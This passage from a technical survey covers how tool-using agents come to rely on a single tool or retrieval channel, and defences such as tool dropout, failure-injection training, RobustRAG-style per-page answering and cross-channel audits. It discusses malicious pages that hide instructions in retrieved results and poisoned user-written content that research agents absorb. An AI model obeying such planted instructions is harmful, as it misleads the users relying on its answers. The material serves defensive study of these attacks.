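Most of the remedies described so far change how a system chooses among its options. They include load-balancing losses, random choice among suitable tools, penalties for unnecessary calls, entropy bonuses, EquiRouter's rule for ties and the Kimi Team's temporary reward for parallel work. TimeClaw, an agent that analyses financial and weather data, instead works without its most-used tools while it is learning.

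TimeClaw's agent learns by writing notes on what worked and adding them to later prompts, while its language model's weights stay fixed. In an exploration phase, it starts several subagents on each practice task and compares their answers with the known result. Liu and colleagues found that agents tend to settle on a few tools that succeed early. The subagents' attempts then become so alike that the agent learns little from comparing them.

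Their remedy, called tool dropout, counts how often the agent has used each tool for a type of task. When the agent starts new subagents, each tool stays visible with probability

keep probability = ((1 + n_min) / (1 + nᵢ))^α

where nᵢ is the tool's count, n_min is the count of the least-used tool and α sets the strength. If the favourite has 49 uses and the least-used tool has 4, then at α = 1 a subagent sees the favourite only 10% of the time. Tools that a task can't do without always stay visible.

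Hiding a tool reduces its share without forcing equal use. If an agent has two tools and picks A whenever A is visible, A's share settles at about 62% at α = 1, because a larger lead would make A visible less often.

On four types of task, dropout lowered the share of calls going to the five most-used tools and led the agent to try more of its tools early on. The full system had the best result on 27 of 30 measures, but it also benefits from its stored notes, and Liu and colleagues did not measure whether dropout alone improved accuracy. Exploration used 300 practice samples per type of task, and a full run took about a day.

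Liu and colleagues treat heavy use of one tool as a fault during exploration and as a result of learning afterwards. Before the agent has compared its tools, heavy use mostly reflects which one happened to succeed first, but after the comparison it can reflect evidence. The dropout formula counts uses, not successes, so it would also hide a tool that is used often because it works well. That is a good reason to stop dropout once exploration ends. But if a tool gets worse later, the agent's notes will still list it as a good choice.

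A simpler rule guarantees each channel a minimum share of calls. Sending 5% of calls to channels that are 10 percentage points less accurate lowers overall accuracy by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. In return, the developer collects evidence about those channels during training. With eight attempts per task, a channel with a 5% share is used 100 times in 250 tasks, while a channel with a 1% share needs 1,250 tasks to reach the same number. The developer can remove the minimum after training to avoid the loss of accuracy.

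Keeping a minimum share of calls on an alternative channel during deployment gives little direct protection, because 95% of answers still depend on the main channel. Suppose the main channel is right 90% of the time, the alternative is right 80% of the time, and a compromised main channel is always wrong. Diverting a call to the alternative then raises the chance of a correct answer by 80 percentage points if the main channel is compromised and lowers it by 10 points if it isn't. Diverting calls therefore improves expected accuracy only if the chance of compromise is above about 11%, in which case the agent should divert all of them.

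Forced calls are more useful as a warning that the main channel has become less accurate. The agent can send 5% of its questions to both channels and still use the main channel's answer, which adds 5% more calls without lowering accuracy. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, these two channels disagree 26% of the time. If the main channel's accuracy falls to 60%, they disagree 44% of the time. An agent that answers 1,000 questions a day would make 50 comparisons and, after that drop, see about 22 disagreements instead of 13, a rise of nearly three standard deviations.

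### Training with missing and false replies

Engineers who build systems with several sensors sometimes switch one off at random during training, so that the system learns to manage with the others. Developers can do the same with an agent's tools, and can also make the tools return false data.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did both while training a customer service agent by reinforcement learning. In some tasks, the original tool worked if the agent tried again. In others, one tool stayed blocked and the agent had to switch to a substitute. In still others, every useful tool stayed blocked and the agent was supposed to hand the task to a person. Other calls failed at random, up to five times per task. Some of these calls returned an error message, while others returned partial, outdated or false data without any warning.

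During training, the prompt also contained a "tool memory" that listed substitute tools, rules for recovering from errors, and how often earlier attempts had recovered. The table shows the percentage of 402 new tasks that a four-billion-parameter model completed.

| Agent | Tools working | Tools failing, original set | Tools failing, substitutes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
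| Before training, with tool memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| After training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| After training, with tool memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training raised success by six to seven points when tools failed, without lowering it when they worked. A smaller model, with eight billion parameters, gained three to four points when tools failed but lost 1.5 points when they worked. The tool memory helped this model more than training did and required no change to its weights. Even with both, the model's success was at least 18 points lower when tools failed than when they worked.

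The substitute tools the researchers added query the same data in different ways, such as finding a product by name. Switching to one helps when a tool stops working, but it can't expose a false entry in the database that both tools use.

Training an agent on one kind of failure only partly prepares it for others. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model on altered tool-use data. The training closed about 27% of the performance gap on failures during execution, which the data did not include. The agent that Chen and colleagues trained on retail tasks gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks with failing tools.

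Too many tool failures during training can slow learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), tools randomly returned error messages. The agent tolerated low error rates, but a 10% rate slowed learning and lowered final performance because fewer attempts succeeded and earned a useful reward. Chen and colleagues used a much higher failure rate, but they also supplied the tool memory and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. Without partial credit, every attempt at 38% of their training tasks would have earned the same reward.

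Agents learn different habits from missing replies than from false ones. When a tool is missing, the agent can learn to use another one, or to answer from memory without checking anything. When a tool gives false replies, the agent can learn to compare sources, but only if it has another source and the false replies are common enough to affect the reward. In the earlier worked example, they had to appear in more than about 2% of tasks. The agent may also learn to spot only the kinds of falsehood its developer thought of.

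### Answering from each source separately

A developer can also design the system to limit each source's influence, without retraining the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each retrieved page separately and then combines the answers. A malicious page can then corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't change how the model reads the other pages.

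For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote among the answers from each page, and the result is guaranteed if the leading answer is ahead among the honest pages by more votes than the attacker has pages. Suppose an attacker can insert one page into ten search results, pushing out the lowest-ranked page and leaving nine honest ones. If the honest pages split six to three, the attacker's vote can't change the winner, but if they split five to four, it can create a tie, and the guarantee fails.

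Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded in different ways. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages. Another version adds up the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each page.

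Xiang and colleagues tested finished models with one malicious page among ten. On 100 questions from the RealtimeQA benchmark, Mistral-7B was right 71% of the time with the keyword method and 69% with ordinary retrieval when there was no attack. When an attack hid instructions in a page, it was right 72% of the time with the keyword method and 5% with ordinary retrieval. The researchers could guarantee a correct answer to only 38% of the questions with the keyword method, because the guarantee covers anything the malicious page might contain, including attacks that nobody has tried.

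Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to generate with the defence. It also suits short answers better than long ones. When Llama 2 wrote biographies, the keyword method lowered its quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100, though the token method lowered it only to 70.6. Questions that need facts from several pages are also difficult. If one page names a company's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace, neither page alone is enough to work out where the company's founder was born. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts.

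*ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), also starts with one answer per page. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If sets tie, it picks the one whose pages the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads the chosen pages together, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords.

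If at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the proof shows that the chance of a malicious page getting through shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows. The method prefers highly ranked pages on the assumption that they are harder to corrupt. That is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider with a website, but an attacker who controls the search provider also controls the ranking.

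*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate answers with a calculation on the retrieved texts. The system forms every possible group of three texts, represents each group as a point and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the points. It then gives the model a weighted average of the texts in the group at the centre. The method guarantees a limit on how far malicious texts can move this average, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

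The guarantee also requires more than half of the groups to be free of malicious texts. Eight texts form 56 groups of three. One malicious text leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers only one malicious text in eight.

Two of these papers each tested their own method and the keyword version of RobustRAG, using Mistral-7B on the Natural Questions benchmark. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary retrieval to the result with the defended system.

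| Tested by | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | RobustRAG | 56.2% → 46.4% | 40.0% → 44.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | ReliabilityRAG | 56.2% → 60.0% | 40.0% → 54.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | RobustRAG | 61% → 67% | 26% → 66% |
| Tan and colleagues | PRA-RAG | 61% → 60% | 26% → 62% |

Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by about ten points in one study and raised it by six in the other. The studies used different attacks and numbers of pages, so the rows are comparable only within a study. The effect on accuracy also depends on the model. Without an attack, PRA-RAG lowered Mistral's accuracy by one point but lowered Vicuna-7B's from 67% to 53%. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

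All three defences need honest pages to outnumber malicious ones, as does *RAGSentinel* (2026), which filters out texts that a second model flags as unusual. One attacker can break this condition by writing several pages. Defences that remove clusters of suspiciously similar pages, such as *GuardRAG* (2026), may also remove honest pages that resemble one another, for example five newspapers' versions of the same agency report.

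Retrieving more pages doesn't necessarily bring in more sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that on many common topics, finished research agents consistently based their reports on the same user-written pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Simple anomaly detection didn't reliably find poisoned content.

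### Choosing channels that fail on different questions

A developer can look for channels that fail on different questions by running the main channel and each candidate on the same questions with known answers, then counting how often both are wrong. Suppose the main channel is wrong 10% of the time. Candidate B is wrong 15% of the time, and its errors correlate at 0.6 with the main channel's. Candidate C is wrong 20% of the time, but its errors are independent of the main channel's. B and the main channel would both be wrong on about 8% of questions, while C and the main channel would both be wrong on 2%.

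B and the main channel are both wrong on 7.9% of questions, while C and the main channel are both wrong on only 2%. On yes-or-no questions, B would therefore contradict 21% of the main channel's mistakes and C would contradict 80%. C is the better check even though it is less accurate than B, but it also raises more false alarms, contradicting a correct answer on 18% of all questions compared with 7% for B. A few hundred questions are enough to show the difference in joint failures, which would number about 40 in 500 for B and 10 for C.

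In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of tools with different weaknesses. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent that diagnoses chest X-rays with six specialist programs. They chose programs with varied designs and training data and did not select them by error correlation, but each one solved some cases that the others missed.

The reward increased as the agent's estimated probability of disease got closer to the truth. The agent gained another 0.1 for correctly overruling the majority of the tools it had called, and lost 0.1 for wrongly doing so. Training also included a larger share of cases on which the tools disagreed than occurs naturally. Accuracy averaged over six test sets was as follows.

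| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most accurate single tool | 74.7% |
| Majority vote, ties counted as no disease | 77.6% |
| Majority vote, ties counted as disease | 70.9% |
| Trained agent | 82.2% |

Much of the agent's advantage came from learning when to trust the minority of tools. Whether a plain vote beat the best single tool depended only on how the vote broke ties.

Most of the benefit came from the first three tools. On three of the test sets, average accuracy was 70.3% with one tool, 71.2% with two, 77.6% with three and 77.8% with all six. This matches the worked example, in which a second source didn't help until a third was added.

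The results with one tool also show how a sensible choice in training can fail later. On two of the three test sets, the agent's accuracy with one tool matches that of the tool CheXagent to a tenth of a point, so the agent probably used CheXagent almost every time. The paper describes the one-tool condition both as a limit on calls and as a smaller set of tools, so the agent may not have had a choice. CheXagent was the most accurate of the six tools on the two image collections used in training, and on one of those, using it alone was as good as using all six. On a collection outside the training data, the agent was right 50.7% of the time with one tool and 66.4% with all six.

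Gan and colleagues didn't test what happens if someone tampers with a tool. All six programs also use the same image, so a mislabelled X-ray could make all of their results wrong.

Independent sources are often scarce. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts the smallest number of organisations an attacker would have to compromise to remove all the evidence for a fact. If a country's sanctions list copies an entry from the United Nations list, the two count as one, because corrupting the UN entry removes both.

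By this count, only about 15% of 70,966 sanctioned people and organisations had three or more independent sources, and roughly three-quarters had one. None of the 450 software packages had three or more. These counts of independent sources are upper limits, since the researchers couldn't trace every hidden dependency.

One system reads each source separately before an agent takes an action such as paying an invoice. It needs more than 2k independent sources to guarantee the right value when up to k of them may be corrupt, so tolerating one corrupt source takes at least three. With only two sources, it can act when they agree and pass the case to a person when they don't. But the same language model reads every source, so a systematic reading error could still affect every reading.

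### An audit for reliance on one channel

A developer can test for these problems by giving the same questions, tools and stored search results to versions of the agent saved before, during and after reinforcement learning, and comparing how they behave.

1. **Record shares.** Log every call by type of question, and count answers given without a tool as uses of memory. Run each question several times. Also record how often the agent tried each channel early in training.
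2. **Remove the main channel.** Block it and measure accuracy again. Record whether the agent switches to another channel, answers from memory or reports that it can't answer.
3. **Falsify the main channel.** Replace the part of its reply that bears on the answer with a plausible falsehood chosen in advance, and leave the rest unchanged. Use questions that another channel can answer correctly. Among the questions on which the agent called the main channel, count how often the falsehood reaches the final answer.
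4. **Repeat the training.** Train again with different random seeds. If the favourite changes from run to run, the agent probably committed too early.

Chen and colleagues placed software between their agent and its tools. This software can block a tool for a whole task or silently alter its replies, so it already does much of what the removal and falsification tests need.

Suppose the audit gives these invented results.

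| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main channel's share of calls | 45% | 92% |
| Accuracy with all channels working | 62% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the main channel removed | 58% | 55% |
| Planted falsehoods that reach the answer | 40% | 65% |

Removing the main channel lowers the agent's score by 4 points before training and by 19 points after it. Twelve of the 15 extra points come from the agent doing better when everything works, which isn't a fault. The other three suggest that it has become slightly worse at using the alternatives. The agent also accepts falsehoods more often, which is a stronger warning because it could have found the right answer elsewhere.

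With about 200 questions per version, a ten-point change in the rate of accepted falsehoods equals two standard errors. For a three-point fall in accuracy to reach the same threshold, each version would need about 2,200 questions. Fewer may be enough if the developer compares the versions question by question.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) did part of such an audit by testing image-reading agents with and without their zoom tool throughout training. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the mistakes the tool caused on questions the model could already answer. It did less to help the agent use the tool to correct its own failures. The study also examined 370 questions that one model got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with the tool available. In 271 of these cases the agent never called the tool, which a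 count of successful answers would not have shown.

### Whether forced variety is worth its cost

The best argument for forcing some variety is that an agent can't learn the value of a backup if the main channel never fails during training. In the X-ray study, extra tools didn't improve results on one of the training collections but added almost 16 points on an outside collection. A developer who tested only on that training collection would have had good reason to remove the extra tools.

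The best argument against keeping several channels in use is that extra calls always take time and money, and answers from worse channels lower accuracy, while the benefit depends on a failure that may never happen. As the earlier examples showed, extra channels can also add risk if the agent doesn't cross-check them.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the developer makes the agent use a variety of channels during training and on a small sample of questions after deployment, and lets it choose the best channel otherwise. The developer can then compare channels, though this lowers accuracy by half a point or adds 5% more calls. It doesn't protect every answer, because that would require checking each one.

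Whether to check every answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a second, independent check costs 5 cents and catches false bank details that appear on one invoice in 10,000. If a false payment loses $5,000, the check prevents an average loss of 50 cents per invoice and is worthwhile, but if it loses $100, the check prevents an average loss of only one cent, which is less than the check costs.

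This calculation leaves out the effect on other people's agents. A developer who moves one agent away from a popular channel bears the full burden of the move but barely reduces that channel's appeal to attackers. Each developer can therefore be right to choose the most popular channel, even if everyone would be safer with their agents spread over several.
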